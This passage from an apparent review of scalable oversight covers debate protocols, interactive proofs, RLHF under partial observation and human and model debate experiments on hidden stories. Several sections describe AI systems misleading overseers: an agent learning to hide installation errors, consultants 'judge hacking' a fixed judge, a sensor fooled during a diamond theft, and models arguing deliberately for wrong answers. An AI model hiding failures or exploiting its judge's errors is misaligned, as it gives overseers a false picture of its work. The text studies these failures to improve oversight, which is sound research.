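If Alice alone speaks and wins by showing any two favourable reports, she wins wrongly in all 10 cases in which exactly two reports support her. The judge does no better than by reading reports at random. A better rule splits the reports into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and requires Alice to show two from the same group. If at least three reports support her, two of them must share a group, so she never loses wrongly. She wins wrongly only when exactly two reports support her and they are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. No rule with one speaker can make fewer than these four mistakes.

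**Simultaneous debate.** Each debater now shows one report without seeing the other's choice. An optimal rule places the five reports in a circle and lets Bob win only if his report is next to Alice's. Suppose reports 1 and 2 support Alice and the other three support Bob. Bob should win, but he has to guess which report Alice will show, because report 5 beats only 1 and report 3 beats only 2. In ten such cases the judge is wrong half the time, for an average of five mistakes. The judge is slightly less accurate with two debaters than with one speaker under the best rule.

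**Sequential debate.** Alice shows one report and Bob then replies with one. This rule gives three mistakes, the fewest possible:

| Alice shows report | Bob wins only if he replies with report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Alice wrongly wins when only reports 1 and 2, or only reports 3 and 4, support her. She wrongly loses when only reports 1, 3 and 5 support her, because Bob has a winning reply to each.

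The rule works because Bob's choice of reply also reveals what he could not show. In the manuscript version of the paper, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) describe how a judge would reason in equilibrium. If Alice shows report 1 and Bob replies with report 3, the judge infers that Bob could not reply with report 2, so report 2 must support Alice. Two reports then support Alice and one supports Bob. Reports 4 and 5 are unknown, so Alice is right with probability 75%. Under the same rule, report 1 does not answer report 3 either, so Alice wins if she shows one of the two and Bob replies with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this, even though all five reports are equally informative.

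People may already judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing that one television channel was better than another. Their opponent had quoted an expert's report about Tuesday's programmes, and the students could answer with an equally good report about Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% thought the Wednesday report was the stronger reply.

A judge would struggle to justify the table of winning replies to anyone who lost under it, and rules that are easier to state make more mistakes. In the manuscript, Glazer and Rubinstein consider five cities, two of which are in the Far East. The best sequential rule that mentions only this grouping requires Bob to answer a Far East city with the other Far East city, and any other city with another one outside the Far East. This rule makes seven mistakes, while a rule that asks one speaker for two cities from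 the same group makes only four. The benefit of having an opponent therefore depends on the judge being able to use a complicated rule.

The debaters can do better still if they may make claims without proving them. Alice names three reports that she says support her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them does not. If she has three favourable reports, Bob cannot refute her. If she has two or fewer, any list of three must contain one that he can use to refute her. The judge reads at most one report and never makes a mistake. The judge could not rely on Alice's list alone, but the threat of a single verifiable rebuttal makes it reliable.

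| Procedure | Mistakes in 32 cases | Accuracy if all cases are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads two random reports | 10 | 69% |
| One speaker, any two reports win | 10 | 69% |
| Simultaneous debate, best rule | 5 | 84% |
| One speaker, best rule | 4 | 88% |
| Sequential debate, best rule | 3 | 91% |
| Alice lists three reports, Bob refutes one | 0 | 100% |

Glazer and Rubinstein did not intend a general theory of debate, and the ranking may change with more evidence or longer exchanges. The last procedure also works only if a single fact can settle the question once Alice has committed herself. If some reports deserved more weight than others, she and Bob could argue about the weights, and no report would prove which weights were right.

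### Verifiers who can look up some of the data

The judge in these models sees only the evidence the debaters choose to show. A verifier with its own access to the evidence, even very limited access, can check a single prover.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) studies a verifier who can look up any entry in a long record but cannot read all of it. The protocol must be complete, as before, but its soundness is weaker. The verifier must be likely to reject a false claim only if the record is *far* from making it true, meaning that more than a chosen fraction ε of the entries would have to change. The protocol cannot guarantee more because a verifier who skips most entries could easily miss one that matters.

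A simple protocol of this kind can check a total. Suppose a ferry company claims that half of its last 2²⁰ sailings, about a million, ran at a loss. The harbour office holds the records and will show the verifier any entry. The protocol has four steps:

1. The company states how many loss-making sailings fall in each half of the record, and the verifier checks that the two numbers add up to the total.
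2. The verifier picks one half at random and asks the company to split that half in the same way.
3. After 20 splits, the company has made a claim about one particular sailing.
4. The verifier looks up that sailing and rejects the company's claim if the record disagrees.

If the company overstates the total by 1% of all sailings, the overstatement averages 0.01 per sailing. Splitting a stretch of the record can move the overstatement from one half to the other, but the average over the two halves stays the same. Because the verifier picks halves at random, the final claim must be false at least 1% of the time. Over 300 runs of the protocol, the verifier would therefore miss the lie with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An honest company would always pass. A verifier working alone would have to look up roughly 10,000 sailings to estimate the share to within one percentage point.

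Asking the company directly about 300 random sailings would not work, because it could tell the truth about each one and still lie about the total. The splits tie the total to the individual entries.

Rothblum and colleagues prove a much more general result, which covers all problems in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. For a record of n entries, the verifier needs roughly √n lookups and a similar amount of communication with the prover. With a trillion entries, that is about a million lookups, ignoring smaller factors. They also show that if the number of rounds is fixed, the amount of lookup and communication needed for some simple problems grows as a power of n.

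In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) consider a verifier with even less access. It receives random labelled examples, such as past sailings marked "cancelled" or "not cancelled", and cannot choose which ones. A prover offers a rule for predicting the labels and claims that it is nearly as accurate as the best rule in an agreed class. In *PAC verification* (for "probably approximately correct"), the verifier must accept a good rule from an honest prover and, with high probability, reject any rule whose error exceeds a fixed multiple of the best error in the class plus a small allowance.

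The verifier needs few examples to measure how often the proposed rule is wrong. If it is wrong 30% of the time, a few hundred sailings will show that. It is harder to check that no other rule in the class is wrong only 10% of the time, since the prover may have found such a rule and withheld it. For one class of rules, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a prover can help the verifier do this with roughly √d examples, where d is the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns its rules can fit. Learning a good rule without help takes a number of examples proportional to d. If d is 10,000, the verifier needs hundreds of examples with the prover's help, compared with many thousands to learn a good rule alone.

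For another class, the prover needs to choose inputs and ask for their labels, but the verifier can check the result using only random examples. For some classes, however, verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, so a prover saves the verifier almost no data.

By the thinking-time test, the verifier at the harbour office mostly lacks computing power, while a verifier with a fixed number of random examples lacks information. Both have evidence that does not come through the prover, and the guarantees would fail if the ferry company supplied the records.

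### Human feedback from a partial view

People who rate AI agents often see only part of what an agent does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF then teaches the agent. In their model, the agent sees the full state of its environment, while the person sees only observations, such as a log file. Each complete run s has a true value G(s), called its return. The person sees observations o, forms a belief about which runs could have produced them, and works out the expected return. The chance that the person prefers o to another set of observations o′ is

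σ(β × [expected return given o − expected return given o′])

where σ converts any number into a probability and β measures how consistently the person picks the run that looks better.

Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything that happened in a run. If a given run s always produces the same observations, RLHF therefore learns how good the run looks to the person, G_obs(s), instead of how good it is, G(s). An agent trained this way on unlimited data would maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs over its runs, while the person wants it to maximise J, the average of G.

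Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The following numbers are invented. An installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6. A visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −7 because the person does not know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or a skipped installation, and the person thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely.

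| Agent's policy | True average, J | Apparent average, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.4 |

The person values an empty log at 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4 and a visible error at −5, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, RLHF would stop doing so only if the person thought that at least 5/7 (about 71%) of empty logs came from hidden failures.

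To describe such failures, Lang and colleagues measure how much the person overestimates runs on average, E⁺, and how much the person underestimates them, E⁻. They compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is truly best, and define two kinds of failure:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. The agent looks better partly because the person overestimates it more.
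- *Overjustification* means that E⁻ and J are both lower. The agent corrects an underestimate, but at a cost that makes the true result worse.

In Lang and colleagues' example of overjustification, a successful installation normally logs no message. If the person suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce a long log that the person would rather not read. They compare this to a student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

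Their main theorem applies when the truly best policy does not look best and the best-looking policy is not truly best. If observations are deterministic, the best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof follows from the definitions, because J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification. The theorem does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

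Grossman's buyer avoids being misled by working out what a seller with something to hide would do. The person in this model instead has a fixed belief about empty logs, which may become wrong as the agent learns. Lang and colleagues note that if the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear. Scepticism alone is not a full remedy, because producing honest evidence lowers J in this model. If the person is too suspicious of empty logs, the result is overjustification instead of deception.

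Lang and colleagues prove that the problem may remain even if the training algorithm has a perfect model of what the person could see and believe. The person's feedback depends only on the return they expect given what they observe, so two return functions with the same expected returns would produce identical feedback. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two kinds of success. That average is compatible with a return function that gives an enormous reward for succeeding with errors hidden, and an agent trained on that function would hide them.

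In four small tests with a simulated person, modelling the person's partial view led to the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback left the right answer ambiguous. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the beliefs assumed for the person cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

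### A tampered sensor

In the installation example, a more detailed log would expose the agent. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers the extreme case, in which the person's only evidence looks the same whether things have gone well or badly. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The owner would still see a diamond, but the AI system may know about the theft because it has learned to predict the effects of actions inside the vault.

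The owner could train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases where people know the answer. The system would score equally well whether it reported what it had worked out about the diamond or predicted what a person watching the camera would believe. These two methods give the same answer whenever the camera is reliable, and differ in exactly the cases that the owner cannot label. Penalising wrong answers does not help, because nobody knows which answers are wrong in those cases. A debate between two copies of the system would reduce to the sealed coin case if neither copy could point to any evidence except the camera.

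Unlike in the coin case, the owner may have the system's weights. If the owner can recover from them what the system has worked out about the diamond, then the owner lacks computing power rather than information. Lang and colleagues suggest letting people query a model about the parts of the environment that matter, which would bring RLHF closer to full observation. They describe this as an unsolved problem because it requires translating the model's internal concepts into human ones.

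### Facts that only the human has

The prover can also lack information. A councillor knows how much the town would mind losing its early ferry, but a model advising on the timetable may not. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) describes such cases as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot has a reason to watch the person and ask questions, because what it learns helps it earn the reward. The person has no reason to mislead it, so even statements the robot can't verify can be informative.

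In RLHF, the rating has to be based on both what is valuable, which the person knows, and what happened, which the agent knows. Suppose a councillor has to approve a timetable, and the best one depends on the town's priorities and on tide data that only the model has. Neither the councillor nor the model can work out the best timetable alone. The councillor could describe the town's priorities honestly and still approve a bad timetable, because the model controls what the councillor learns about the tides.

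## Experiments that hide information from the judge

In theory, a judge who lacks information can still reach the right verdict if the debaters can show real evidence and cannot forge any. Irving and colleagues tried this in 2018 with pictures, because language models could not yet hold a useful debate. They wanted to study debaters that reason better than their judge, but most AI systems at the time were weaker than people, so they let the debaters see something the judge could not. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

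### A judge that sees six pixels

The pictures came from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to name a digit from six pixels of the pen stroke, chosen at random. With ten possible answers, it was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a version that saw four pixels. The researchers then stopped training the network and used it as the judge.

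Two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both named their digits before the first move. They took turns revealing one pixel of the stroke until the judge had seen six (or four). The judge then rated which of the two digits was more likely, and the player who had named it won. Neither player could misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that misled the judge.

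The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to score them. To give the liar its best chance, Irving and colleagues ran the game with each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won with any of them. They also tried a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

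| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Naming the digit in advance made lying much harder, because the liar could no longer change which digit it claimed in response to the honest player's pixels. Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only pixels of the stroke, which prevented the honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

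They also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could talk to the judge and draw rectangles, but each could reveal only one pixel per game. In informal play, the honest side usually won once the players knew the game. One pixel was enough because a debater could claim that a pixel was green without revealing it. If the claim was false, an opponent who knew this could reveal the pixel and win, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounted to conceding it.

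The digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels. It did not test whether a single player choosing all the pixels would have done as well.

### The pixel game with a consultant

In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the game to make that comparison. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. They used three sets of images: digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles. They tested each set in its original form and in an altered form, in which every class had the same average image and the same correlations between pixels.

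A consultant named a class, such as "3" or "coat", and showed the four cells that best supported it. In debate, the first agent named a class, and an opponent chose two of the four cells to make that class look less likely. As in open consultancy, the first agent named whichever class would end up with the highest rating from the judge, whether or not it was correct. The main measure was how often the named class was correct, since that is the answer a user would receive.

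The researchers also varied how strongly the agents optimised. At full strength, an agent made its best move. At lower strengths, it picked at random from its best few moves, and at zero strength it chose cells completely at random. A zero-strength consultant named the class that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

In the first set of tests, the judge had learned from random cells and did not learn any further. The table shows how often each answer was correct.

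| Images | Judge alone, four random cells | Zero-strength agent | Full-strength consultant | Full-strength debate | Network that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, altered | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 97.0% |
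| Animals and vehicles | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Stronger consultants gave worse answers on all six sets, by 3 to 23 percentage points, because they had found unusual combinations of cells that fooled the judge. This is *judge hacking*, in which a prover wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Debate did much better, but it hardly improved on choosing cells at random. Even at its best strength, debate beat the zero-strength agent by less than 3 points. The researchers concluded that the opponent mostly kept the first agent away from the misleading combinations.

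They then trained new judges on the cells that the agents actually chose, along with the correct answers. When these judges could also see which class the first agent had named, consultancy and two-turn debate both reached about 94% accuracy on the digits and 75% to 76% on the altered clothing. No form of debate clearly beat consultancy. The judges had learned to accept the named class almost every time. This did little harm, because training penalised them for accepting false claims that the cells could have exposed, so agents gained little by making such claims.

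These results probably understate what an opponent can do. Half of the cells in a debate came from a player trying to lower the judge's rating, so the judge saw less evidence for the right answer. Random cells also reveal a lot about an image, while random lines from a book would rarely be enough to answer a particular question about it. Overseers of an advanced system would also lack the correct answers needed to train a judge this way.

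### What a judge with four cells lacks

The judge in both pixel experiments lacks information. Four cells of a 3, for example, may look exactly like four cells of an 8, and no amount of computation would reveal which digit they came from. For the digits, the handover test closes almost the whole gap, since a network of the same design is right 99.2% of the time when it sees the full image. For the animals and vehicles, such a network is right only 70.9% of the time with the full image. Larger networks do far better on these photographs, so the judge probably lacks computing power as well.

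The judge's training adds another computational gap. On the altered clothing, the full-strength consultant's answers were right 50.6% of the time with the judge trained on random cells and 75.5% with the judge trained on chosen cells, though both judges saw four cells. The comparison is not exact, because the second judge also saw the named class and its consultant searched only 1,296 sets of cells per image. Still, the first judge seems to have drawn worse conclusions from the evidence than a network of similar size could have.

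Debate's theoretical advantage over a single prover comes from narrowing a long argument to one step that the judge can check, but a class name and four cells leave almost nothing to narrow. When the researchers let agents attach a one-bit message to each cell, accuracy stayed about the same. They suggest that arguments help most when the judge lacks computing power, because a judge who lacked only information could work out the arguments from the evidence. The pixel games therefore provide little evidence about debates in which people or models explain what their evidence means.

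### A story that the judge cannot read

Later experimenters wanted evidence that debaters could argue about in words, so they replaced the image with a story. They took questions from QuALITY, mostly about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words, and kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each. In the full version of the design, the debaters have the story and the judge never sees it. Because the events are invented, general knowledge gives the judge little help. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges' initial confidence in each answer was within five percentage points of 50% in 91% of cases.

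The debaters can quote the story, and software checks each quotation against the text. In Khan and colleagues' version, the software labelled matching quotations as verified and all others as unverified, and they instructed the judge to trust only the verified ones. They stress that their results depend on this check. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell which story was real.

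An accurate quotation can be used to support a false conclusion. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a story about an alien ship that has captured some people. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The debater defending the wrong answer accurately quotes the ship's worry that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, then infers that the masters must be bounty hunters. The other debater replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

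### Two studies that found no gain

Earlier that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested opposing arguments without replies. They hired 14 experienced writers, who produced one argument for each answer to 1,472 questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. They recruited 194 judges online and had three judge each question. Unlike judges in the later studies, these judges could look at the whole story, but only for 90 seconds.

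The judges alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Nobody judged the same question in more than one condition. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations added, but adding the arguments as well did not improve it further (71.7%). The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

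Of the 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after some had misled them. The researchers thought the problem might be that each writer had made a case without answering the other side.

In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues therefore had ten writers rebut the existing arguments. They picked the best 16 of 32 trial judges and allowed them up to five minutes per judgement, again with access to the story. Judges could also decline to answer. Under the first payment rule, this paid off if they were less than 60% sure, and under the second if they were less than 75% sure. These are the results after judges had seen everything in their condition:

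| Judge's material | Should abstain below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Story, quotations, arguments and replies | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Story and quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Story, quotations, arguments and replies | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

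The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either rule. They did not seem badly written, since people who checked a sample of them against the stories rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues gave judges no direct access to the story. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including 12 students from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. Judges had no time limit, could ask questions, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. In other sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, while people still judged.

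| Protocol | Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | People | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy | People | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate | GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy | GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The researchers did not run a separate direct-answer baseline, but the judges' starting estimates suggest it would be near 50%. The researchers estimated that a judge who had read the story would score about 92.5%. Judges of debates between people scored within nine points of that, although the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

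The scores are less encouraging than the accuracies. A judge who gave each answer a 50% probability and stopped immediately would score −1, and only judges of debates between people scored higher. Judges in the other three conditions were right at least 74% of the time, but they lost more through overconfident mistakes and extra rounds than they gained.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of those where it argued for the right one. Perhaps catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie revealed the right answer, while an honest consultant could never remove all doubt. GPT-4's poor lying would explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4, since judges need less protection from a consultant who lies badly.

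The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy among people is only weak evidence by itself. It was barely statistically significant, with p = 0.04 before adjusting for differences between judges and p = 0.049 after. The researchers also did not randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy. They started collecting debates in February 2023 and introduced consultancy only in June, when the participants had more practice and the group had partly changed.

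### Debates between models

Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with language models as the debaters. Their debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, each choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for every argument. The judges were language models or people. For the human tests, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21, selected by how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. They made 953 judgements on 47 questions. A separate test on 24 questions measured how well people did by guessing without a transcript.

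| Condition | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Alone, with the story | At least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge rose from chance to 92.5% when it received the story, so almost all of its original difficulty came from missing information. Debate recovered about 60% of the difference. The human estimate comes from earlier readers of a broader set of questions, so 88% may be further below the true limit than it appears.

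People were also better at recognising when a debate had not settled the question. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts in which the human judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. The model judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was consistently overconfident and sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. That model dates from 2023 and is far behind current ones, so its results as a judge are now mainly of historical interest.

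Michael et al. and Khan et al. both read through the wrong verdicts and found similar causes. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest consultant (52% of the mistakes examined by Michael et al. and 74% of those examined by Khan et al.). In debate, it was that an honest debater overlooked better evidence (46% and 67%). More skilful provers would make the problem in consultancy worse and the one in debate less common.

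### Why the later studies found a gain

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit and the 2022 studies did not. Their debates had no fixed end, so debaters always had to expect another rebuttal. Their judges could question the debaters. And their judges could not read the story.

The results from Khan and colleagues make the first two less likely. Their debates had exactly three rounds, and people were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. When the researchers varied the number of rounds, model judges did best after one or two.

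The third reason is more convincing. A judge who has the whole story for even 90 seconds can search it for a name or check the context of a quotation, and so depends much less on the debaters. In the two-turn study, judges with the story and the quotations were already right about 81% to 83% of the time when they chose to answer, which left less room for improvement than a starting accuracy of 48% or 60%.

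The studies also used different baselines. The judges who did best in the 2022 studies saw quotations that two opposing writers had selected, but no arguments. In the single-turn study, these quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points over the story alone, depending on the type of question. The written arguments did not help. The later studies compared arguments and quotations together with either consultancy or no help.

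Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Free argument helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. This fits what Parrish and colleagues saw with people. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

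The two groups of results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Opposing debaters helped judges by selecting passages, and there is little evidence that their explanations added anything. Neither of the later studies tested people who had only the quotations, without the story or the arguments, so the explanations may still matter to human judges who depend entirely on the debaters.

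### Better debaters and better consultants

Training with a protocol will make provers better at winning, so it matters whether judges become more or less accurate as a result. Khan and colleagues approximated this improvement in provers without training any debaters. They made 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models by having the models choose among several drafts or revise their drafts in response to criticism. The debaters then played a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

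The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of 11. Calculating a debater's overall rating does not require knowing which answers are correct. The researchers then used the correct answers to rate each debater separately on arguing the right side and the wrong side.

Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On 400 other questions, each debater argued against a copy of itself, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. But the judge was less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because a persuasive consultant wins more often with either answer. In a debate, both sides are equally persuasive, so the side with better evidence has the advantage.

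In the pixel game, consultants' answers also got worse as the consultants optimised harder against a judge that had stopped learning. But debate mostly stayed level in this game instead of improving.

The link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened when a model other than the judge selected the drafts. The tournament may also show that more capable models find better evidence, rather than that pressure to win makes a given model more truthful, because a debater's rating depended more on the underlying model than on the amount of selection, and stronger debaters used more quotations that were long and genuine.

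The ratings also only partly carried over to human judges. People were less accurate when judging two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than when judging GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was about the same for the two weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated one 139 points above the other.

### What hiding a story leaves untested

When the story is hidden, the judge has to decide what a few passages show and whether the other side has left something out. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both warn that their findings may not apply when the debaters reason better than the judge.

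The evidence is also unusually easy to present. The average debate between people revealed about 1,000 characters of a 27,700-character story, and this was usually enough. An expert whose judgement rests on thousands of examples may have no short passage to quote. A language model may also know something from its training without being able to cite a source that software could check. Even within the stories, some answers were hard to prove by quotation, and Khan and colleagues found this problem in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong.

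The design also makes honest debating fairly easy, because both debaters have the same short text and an honest one can usually find the passage that exposes a lie. Obfuscated arguments were a serious problem in the earlier physics debates, but not in Michael and colleagues' experiments.

The judges had no strong opinions about these invented events beforehand, so the experiments do not show whether a quotation would change the mind of someone who already believed the wrong answer. They also provide little evidence about highly skilled deception, because the models had been trained partly for honesty and the human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would have worked. Other researchers have since trained debaters on the same stories, and Kenton and colleagues tested hidden text alongside other kinds of gaps between the judge and the debaters.

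## Whether hidden information can stand in for a gap in ability

Researchers hid stories from judges to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Khan and colleagues called the debaters, who had the story, the stronger models and the judges, who did not, the weaker ones, although GPT-4-Turbo filled both roles in their main tests with model judges. Applying their results to future systems requires an argument by analogy:

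1. The overseer of a very advanced AI system will be unable to do the task alone.
2. A judge who cannot see the text is also unable to do the task alone.
3. A protocol that helps one judge who cannot do the task alone will help any other, whatever the reason for the difficulty.
4. Debate helps the judge who cannot see the text, so it should help the future overseer.

The first premise describes the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. The second is easy to confirm, since GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% on two-choice questions about the hidden stories. The third is false as a general claim about protocols, because a protocol can work for a judge who lacks information and fail for one who lacks computing power, or the reverse. Suppose provers may show the judge hidden evidence but may not say anything. They can open the sealed box to show which side of the coin is up, but they cannot help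 a judge factor 8051, because the judge already has the number. If they may speak but have no evidence to show, they can settle the factoring question by answering "83 × 97", but answering "heads" does not help the judge with the coin.

Debate with verified quotations lets provers give the judge missing information and help it with reasoning, so it might work both for judges that lack information and for judges that lack computing power. Experiments that hide a text from the judge test only the first kind, so the second needs a separate test.

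### The case for hiding the text

A judge that knows something about a question can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge, in which case the experiment reveals little about debate. Hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the debaters. It also means the researcher knows what causes the gap between the judge and the debaters, and can close it by giving the text back to the judge.

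Khan and colleagues also wanted to use the best available model as the judge. The choice of judge mattered even when the story was hidden. GPT-4-Turbo gained a great deal from debate, but Claude 2.1 gained only a little and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no clear gain. A weak judge could therefore have obscured the benefit of a good protocol.

Stories also have a practical advantage, because a debater can nearly always find some passage in a long story that seems to support a tempting wrong answer. On question sets such as MMLU, which covers school and college subjects, models assigned the wrong answer often conceded or admitted the errors in their own case, and Khan and colleagues could not stop this by rewording the instructions. A concession reveals the right answer to the judge, so it raises accuracy in a way that would not last if the debater were more determined to lie.

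*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the aim of oversight as feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for it and had unlimited ability to reflect. These two conditions roughly match the handover and thinking-time tests. Hiding the story from a judge withholds some of the debaters' reasons but leaves the judge able to reflect as well as they can.

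### Trials with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues chose hidden stories after other designs had failed. In their first trials, GPT-4 both debated and judged, and every participant had the same information. On ten question sets, they compared debate with the best result from several ways of prompting a single model, such as giving it worked examples or having it reason step by step. Debate did better only on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Taking the best of several results favours the single model slightly, but probably not enough to explain debate's losses on the other nine sets.

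The judge's accuracy without debate was above 70% on all of these sets, so the team also tried GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. That attempt failed too, as did debates in which GPT-4 argued and the weaker Claude 2 judged.

In a 2024 online discussion of the paper, one commenter wrote that its abstract overstated the findings. The commenter noted that the experiments treated AI systems and their judges as equally intelligent and different only in knowledge, which might or might not be true in the future. Because other designs had failed, the commenter argued, readers should conclude that the team had found a case where debate works, rather than that it had picked an interesting task and debate had worked on it. The commenter suggested testing debate on physics questions with a much weaker judge and comparing the results with that judge's own attempts at the problems.

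One of the paper's authors agreed that other kinds of task needed testing, and offered an explanation for the failures. If a model is usually right alone, a debate mostly adds noise to its decision, and if it is usually wrong, debaters based on the same model lack the ability to make valid arguments. The author did not consider the failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had not trained any models and had spent only a few weeks on these trials. Improving a model by having copies of it debate is also a different goal from helping a weaker judge supervise a stronger model.

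The commenter had a similar explanation for the failures with weaker judges, which was that the right pair of models did not yet exist. On this view, GPT-3.5 was too weak to judge a debate constructively. Only the most capable models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude, could do so, but they were too close to the debaters' level for debate to make a measurable difference.

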